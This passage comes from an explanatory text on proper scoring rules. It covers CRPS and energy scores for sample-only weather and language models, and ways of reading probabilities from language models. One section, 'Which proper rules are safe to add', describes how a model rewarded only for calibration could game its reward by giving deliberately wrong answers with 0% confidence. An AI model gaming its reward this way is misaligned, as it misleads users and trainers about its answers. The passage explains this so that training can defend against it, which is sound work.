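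The reason is that score matching compares only the slopes of the log densities. Close to 20 metres, multiplying the density by 0.9 or by 0.5 gives the same slope. The two models' slopes differ only around 15 metres, and fewer than one reading in 30,000 falls within a metre of that point. The example of weekends that are always wet or always dry has the same problem. Yu and colleagues also note that score matching has difficulties where there is little data.

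Nagai and Yano cite a related result by Frederic Koehler and colleagues, who bounded the variance of score matching using a Poincaré inequality. Under this inequality, the variance of any function is at most a constant times its average squared slope. A function that is 0 in the lower cluster and 1 in the upper one has a variance of 1/4, but it slopes only in the nearly empty gap, so the constant has to be enormous. The bound on the variance of score matching is then very large, which fits the example, although an upper bound alone can't show that score matching does badly.

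Adding noise to the data can fill the gap. If a builder adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 metres to the readings and blurs the model in the same way, the mistake about the gate adds about 0.0065 to the expected loss, roughly 850 times as much as before. Denoising score matching avoids the need to blur the model. It trains a network to predict the noise in each noisy reading, and the best prediction can be used to find the slope of the blurred density.

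A fit to heavily blurred data shows the relative weight of the clusters but not their exact shape, so modellers repeat the fit at several noise levels, from heavy to light. The rival method that produced the best face images in the 2021 comparison uses this approach. Yu and colleagues point out that it relies on a carefully chosen schedule of noise levels.

Another approach changes the loss. Ordinary score matching corresponds to a random walk that drifts towards higher density and takes a very long time to cross from one cluster to the other. Yilong Qin and Andrej Risteski extended Koehler's analysis to losses that correspond to other random processes. A process that moves between the clusters faster gives a tighter bound on the variance.

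Noise-contrastive estimation can also detect the mistake, as long as the noise covers both clusters. If half the noise falls in each cluster, real readings and noise are equally common in both. A model that puts 90% of its weight on the open gate can't predict this for any value of c.

If the builder already knows where the clusters are, she can count the readings in each to estimate its share, and use score matching only for the shape of each cluster. With 1,000 readings, the estimated share from the open gate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

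## Models that give only samples or text

An unnormalised model gives the relative weights of two outcomes, but a weather simulation gives only samples. Each run produces one possible forecast of tomorrow's weather, drawn from a distribution with no explicit formula. Many neural networks also turn random noise into draws, and a language model produces text. A scorer could fit a normal curve to the draws and apply the logarithmic rule to it, but the loss would then depend partly on the choice of curve. Some proper scoring rules avoid this problem because they need only the draws.

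### Scoring draws by their distances

Suppose the outcome is a number y, such as tomorrow's temperature, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the loss

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where E means the average over draws. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between two draws.

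The formula comes from the Brier rule. For a threshold of, say, 20 °C, let F be the forecast probability that the temperature is at most 20 °C, and let o be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A draw and the outcome fall on opposite sides of the threshold with probability F(1 − o) + (1 − F)o, and two draws do so with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half the second probability from the first gives (F − o)², the Brier loss for that threshold. The distance between two numbers is the width of the range of thresholds that separate them, so adding up the Brier losses over all thresholds gives the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and that meteorologists use it more than any other rule for real-valued quantities.

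Without the second term, a model would do best by drawing the median every time. The earlier rainfall belief gives probability 0.6 to 0 millimetres, probability 0.1 to 1 millimetre and probability 0.3 to 10 millimetres. Draws from this distribution are on average 4.26 millimetres from the outcome, while a model that always draws 0 is on average 3.1 millimetres away. Subtracting half the average distance between draws lowers the expected loss to 2.13 for the model that draws from its belief and leaves it at 3.1 for the model that always draws 0.

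If the outcome has several coordinates, the energy score uses the same formula with Euclidean distances. Applying the CRPS to each coordinate separately would check only the coordinates' individual distributions. Take the earlier climate where it rains on both days of a weekend or on neither, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast that treats the days as independent has the same total expected CRPS as the true distribution, 0.5, but its expected energy score is 0.427, compared with 0.354 for the true distribution.

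The energy score stays strictly proper if the distances are raised to any power between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, it reduces to the squared error of the forecast's mean, so different distributions with the same mean get the same score.

### Estimating the loss from two draws

In practice a program estimates these averages from a few draws. Suppose a model draws 1 and 3, and the outcome is 2. Each draw is 1 away from the outcome, so the first term is 1. The plug-in estimate treats the two draws as the whole forecast. It averages the distance over all four ordered pairs, including each draw paired with itself, which gives (0 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1. Subtracting half of this average from the first term gives an estimated loss of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The unbiased estimate, which meteorologists call the fair CRPS, doesn't pair draws with themselves. The average distance is then 2, and the estimated loss is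 1 − 1 = 0.

The plug-in estimate is correct for a forecaster who means that 1 and 3 each have a 50% chance, but wrong for training a model that will later produce many other draws. With M draws, one in every M pairs has a distance of zero only because it pairs a draw with itself, so the estimate subtracts too little for spread. When M is 2, it subtracts on average half of what it should.

The model can then lower its loss by bunching its draws together. Suppose the temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the model draws from a normal distribution with the right mean and an adjustable spread. Training on the plug-in estimate leads to a standard deviation of 0.38 °C with two draws and 0.96 °C with 50. The unbiased estimate leads to 1 °C for any number of draws, so the model can be trained with few draws. This saves computation because each draw requires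 a full run of a large network.

The unbiased estimate has a weakness when there are only two draws. If one equals the outcome exactly, the loss is zero whatever the other is. For example, draws of 2 and 100 with an outcome of 2 have a loss of 49 − 49 = 0. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out in *AIFS-CRPS* that this is more likely to cause trouble when a program rounds its numbers heavily to save computation. They train instead on a mixture of 95% of the unbiased estimate and 5% of the plug-in estimate, which gives those two draws a loss of 1.2. Their model is a forecasting model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and its high-resolution version was trained with two draws at a time. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes another model, which kept the purely unbiased estimate because a second loss constrained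 the draws and the problem did not arise.

### Weather models trained on samples

The first neural networks for global weather forecasting minimized squared error, which elicits the mean. If a storm could take either of two paths, the mean shows a weaker storm spread across both. Forecasts from these networks therefore lose small-scale detail at longer lead times. Lang and colleagues show that each draw from their CRPS-trained model keeps realistic detail ten days ahead.

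*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts 15 days in six-hour steps on a quarter-degree grid. At each step, it uses 32 random numbers to adjust the whole network. The team trained four copies separately, using the unbiased CRPS with two draws and averaging the loss over every location and variable.

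In tests on the weather of 2023, with 56 draws for each forecast, FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast, DeepMind's earlier model, on 99.9% of the quantities compared. The average reduction was 6.5%. FGN also produced forecasts eight times as fast, because GenCast has to refine each step repeatedly. But each copy of FGN has about 180 million parameters, compared with 57 million for GenCast, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the choice of loss.

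FGN's loss scores each location separately, so it rewards the right distribution at each location but doesn't penalise maps in which neighbouring towns have unrelated weather. FGN's maps were nevertheless realistic, and they were better than GenCast's on most of the tests of joint structure that Alet and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the network's design, in which only 32 random numbers produce all the variation and affect every location at once. The network therefore can't easily vary one town's weather without varying its neighbours'.

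Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, compared three training losses for ECMWF's model at a resolution of about one degree. One version was trained with the CRPS at each location, one with the energy score of the whole map, and one with energy scores of small neighbourhoods. Neighbourhood scores can miss dependence between distant places, so the third loss also included a small amount of the whole-map score to make it strictly proper.

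The three versions had broadly similar skill. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version did somewhat better and the whole-map version somewhat worse. These preliminary results suggest that strict propriety for the whole map adds little when the network's design already produces coherent maps.

### Counting matches between discrete draws

If we set the distance between two discrete outcomes to 0 when they are the same and 1 when they differ, the CRPS formula gives half the several-outcome Brier loss. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to the scoringrules software package, classes the CRPS, the energy score and the Brier score as kernel scores, which compare forecasts and outcomes using a measure of similarity between pairs of outcomes.

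The estimate is simplest as a reward, where larger is better. If P(x) is the forecast probability of x and y is the outcome, the Brier reward is

2P(y) − the sum of P(x)² over all x,

which is 1 minus the Brier loss. To estimate it, take two draws, add one for each draw that matches the outcome, and subtract one if the draws match each other. Each draw matches the outcome with probability P(y), and the two draws match each other with a probability equal to the sum of the squares, so the estimate is right on average.

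Suppose the weather model draws rain, cloud and sun with probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and it rains.

| Two draws | Probability | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both rain | 0.442 | 1 |
| One rain, one not | 0.446 | 1 |
| Cloud and sun | 0.044 | 0 |
| Both cloud or both sun | 0.068 | −1 |

The average is 0.820, which equals the exact reward, 1.330 − 0.510. A single estimate is very noisy, but the noise averages out over a test set with many cases.

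The score must subtract for draws that match each other, because a reward for matching the outcome alone would be a version of the linear rule from the first section, and a model would do best by drawing rain every time. The logarithmic rule has no such estimate, because the average of any estimate from a fixed number of draws is a polynomial in the probabilities, and a logarithm is not a polynomial.

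### A language model without token probabilities

Language models normally produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) presents CALM, a model that predicts four tokens at once. A separate network compresses each group of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, and CALM generates the next vector from the preceding text and random noise. This takes fewer steps, but CALM no longer has a list of options to apply softmax to, and nobody can compute the probability of a given vector.

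Shao and colleagues trained CALM with the energy score, using eight draws from the model at each step. The network that compresses tokens into vectors gives a narrow distribution of acceptable vectors for each group of tokens, so they also took 100 draws of the target from it to reduce noise. The energy score depends on the units of these vectors, so it can't be used to compare CALM with ordinary language models.

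For that comparison, they turned each vector back into tokens and used the two-draw Brier estimate. They averaged the estimate separately for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, then multiplied the geometric mean of the four averages by 100 to get a score they call BrierLM. The same measure works for ordinary language models, since they can produce draws too. Across ordinary models of various sizes and training stages, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 with the logarithmic loss, so the two measures rank these models in almost the same order.

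All the models below were trained on the same collection of text, and Shao and colleagues tested them on Wikipedia articles. Training compute is in units of 10²⁰ operations and running compute in units of 10⁸ operations per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Running compute | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Ordinary, medium | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
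| Ordinary, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM, medium | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM, large | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

Shao and colleagues emphasise that the medium CALM needs 44% less training compute than the small ordinary model, but it also scores lower. Interpolation between the medium and large ordinary models suggests that an ordinary model matching the largest CALM's BrierLM of 8.53 would need about as much compute to train, though about 40% more to run. All of these models are very small by current standards.

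A builder can change the temperature of a model that gives only samples. If she draws twice and keeps the result only when the draws agree, each outcome appears in proportion to the square of its probability. For the weather model this gives (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), the same distribution as softmax at a temperature of 0.5. Shao and colleagues extend the method to every temperature between 0 and 1. These temperatures make a forecast more confident, so the method can't correct an overconfident model.

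### Three readings of a language model

Suppose someone asks an ordinary language model whether tomorrow will bring rain, cloud or sun. There are three common ways to get a probability of rain from it.

One way to get probabilities is to look at the raw scores of the answer tokens. If "rain", "cloud" and "sun" have scores of (2, 1, 0), softmax over these three tokens gives rain 66.5%. Other tokens have scores too, so the model might begin with "rain" only 33% of the time and put half its probability on openings such as "It" or "Probably". Renormalising over the three answers ignores those openings, so the 66.5% is misleading if most replies that begin with "It" go on to predict sun. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) similarly warns that the first token may be a preliminary comment instead of the answer.

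Some models write a numerical answer such as 23 as two tokens, 2 and 3. The probability of 23 is then the probability of 2 multiplied by the probability of 3 given 2. The answer is 2 only if the text ends after that token. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses this method and discards cases where the valid answers among the top five tokens have a total probability below 0.90.

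Another way to estimate a probability is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, which works even if the provider hides the model's raw scores. If the model answers immediately with a single token and the temperature is 1, the frequency of an answer approaches its token probability as the number of samples grows. With 50 samples, a frequency near 66.5% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the same model's expected frequency of "rain" from 66.5% to 87%. The person counting must also decide which replies count as the same answer, and a reply such as "probably rain" may not clearly match any of them.

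The gap between token probabilities and sampled frequencies is largest when the model writes out its reasoning first. Suppose 60% of its attempts end in an argument for rain and 40% in an argument for sun. In each attempt, the answer follows from the argument already written, so the chosen token has a probability near 100%, even though the sampled frequency of rain is 60%.

The third way is to ask for a probability and read the number the model writes. A scoring rule can treat this number like any other reported probability, but the number is sampled text, so it may differ between attempts. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) tries to reduce this variation by averaging the most likely numbers, weighted by their token probabilities. If the model would write 70 with probability 0.6 and 60 with probability 0.4, the average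 is 66. The method failed when some of the most likely tokens were not numbers.

A model may also state its probability as a word such as "likely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests whether models use such words consistently by giving a model a number, asking for a matching word, and then asking in a separate query what number the word means. Some error is unavoidable if the model uses only a few words. For example, if it describes everything from 60% to 80% as "likely", a reader can't recover 65% from the word.

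### Why the readings disagree

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that different ways of reading a probability from a language model disagree because they measure different things. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Developers first train the model to continue existing text, scoring it with the logarithmic rule. A model that fits the text perfectly says "heads" as often as writers do, which may be 70% of the time if people mention heads more readily than tails. Later training usually rewards correct answers, so the best policy is to say "heads" every time, for the same reason that zero-one loss elicits the most likely outcome. If asked for the probability of heads, the model should write 60%. The three readings are therefore 70%, 100% and 60%, even though the model has made no mistake.

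On this view, token probabilities that exceed accuracy are not necessarily a sign of overconfidence. A model that always gives its best guess puts a probability near 100% on that guess, however unsure it is. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, when asked to flip a coin and roll a die, both answered heads and 4 in every sample. The 100% frequency of heads is poor evidence that either model estimates a coin's chance of landing heads at 100%.

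Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it. They acknowledge that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, but say that better training can fix this without changing the model's task. Their argument is about a perfect model. A real model's token probability may carry information that its stated probability lacks, and a builder can recalibrate the token probability using past questions with known answers.

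Earlier experiments had mixed results. Wagner and Abend cite a 2023 study in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities, while *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* cites a 2024 study of health questions in which token probabilities were more accurate, especially for small models.

### Comparing the readings and training the stated one

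Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared two of the readings on the same answers and then trained a model to state better probabilities. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes text more likely if it earns a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their alternative subtracts a Brier loss. If the model states a probability q that its answer is correct, the reward is

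c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

They trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table shows the results on new questions of the same kind. It also shows the figures for always stating 63%, which can be calculated from the accuracy. Calibration error and AUROC mean the same as in the section on decisions.

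| Source of the probability | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Usual reward, answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Usual reward, always 63% | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Brier term added, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

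The model trained with the usual reward was wrong 37% of the time, and its stated probabilities had the same losses as if it had claimed certainty in every answer. Their AUROC was 0.50, so their order contained no information that recalibration could recover. The model's token probabilities were almost as overconfident, but they were higher for the correct answer in 72% of pairs of correct and wrong answers (an AUROC of 0.72), so recalibration could make them useful. They were much less informative on mathematics problems, where their AUROC was 0.52.

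Adding the Brier term to the reward made the stated probabilities nearly as good as the token probabilities at separating right from wrong answers, and far better calibrated. Accuracy hardly changed. Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a probability helped less. With the usual reward, this lowered the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas with the Brier term the error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

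On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the Brier term reduced the average calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. The model also assigned probabilities that added up to more than one across competing answers to the same question, like the incoherent credences discussed earlier.

All of these questions had known answers when the model saw them. With forecasting questions, nobody knows the answer yet, and events that occur together can make many forecasts wrong at once. The results are therefore good evidence that a proper rule can train a model to state its confidence, but weaker evidence about which reading would forecast best.

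### Which proper rules are safe to add

When a model chooses its own answer, a proper scoring rule alone can reward it for being wrong on purpose. Under the Brier rule, an answer that is correct with probability p has an expected loss of p(1 − p) if the model states p as its confidence. This loss is zero at both p = 1 and p = 0, so a model can get a perfect score by answering that Paris is the capital of Peru and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which trained only for calibration, allow this.

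Adding 1 for a correct answer removes the incentive. The expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. The logarithmic rule doesn't work here. With the same bonus, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and −0.19 for one that has an even chance. The model would rather give nonsense than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

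The difference comes from the slope of G, the convex function from the first section. With a bonus of λ for a correct answer, an honest model's expected score is λp + G(p), so λ must be at least as large as the steepest downward slope of G. For the Brier rule, the slope is 2p − 1, which never falls below −1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic rule, the slope falls without limit as p approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough. Damani and colleagues prove their result for bounded proper rules with a suitable bonus.

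This problem does not arise if the question fixes the event. A model that must give the probability of rain tomorrow can't replace rain with something easier to predict, so any strictly proper rule gives it an incentive to report that probability honestly.

### Better scores that are not more useful

Stating 63% for every answer would have lowered the HotpotQA Brier loss from 0.37 to 0.23, close to the 0.21 reached by training, without helping anyone decide which answers to check. The improvement in AUROC, from 0.50 to 0.69, is better evidence that training made the probabilities useful. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence. This weighted vote chose the correct answer more often than an ordinary majority vote.

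In another experiment, extra training improved a model's Brier loss but made its answers less accurate. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Damani and colleagues trained one version of the model on 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty. On unfamiliar questions outside mathematics, this version had the lowest Brier loss of all the methods, 0.24, compared with 0.28 for the version without the examples. But its accuracy was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the version without the examples and 47.8% for the original model. They suspect that the extra training erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

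Even when two models forecast the same events, the one with the lower loss can be less useful. *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* (Li, 2025) explains why Prophet Arena, which tests language models on real prediction-market questions, reports betting returns alongside Brier losses. To illustrate Li's argument with numbers, suppose half the events are in sport and half in finance, and two models, A and B, give these probabilities.

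| Events | True probability | Market price | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Finance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Model A has the lower average excess Brier loss, 0.02 compared with 0.045. But its forecasts always match the market prices, so a trader who follows them has no reason to bet. A trader who follows B bets against the favourites in sport, where the prices are fair and she breaks even on average. In finance, she buys tickets for 30 cents that are worth 50, an expected profit of 67 cents per dollar. Training that turned B into A would more than halve its excess Brier loss but eliminate the trader's profit. For someone who can't see the market prices, though, A's forecasts would still be better.
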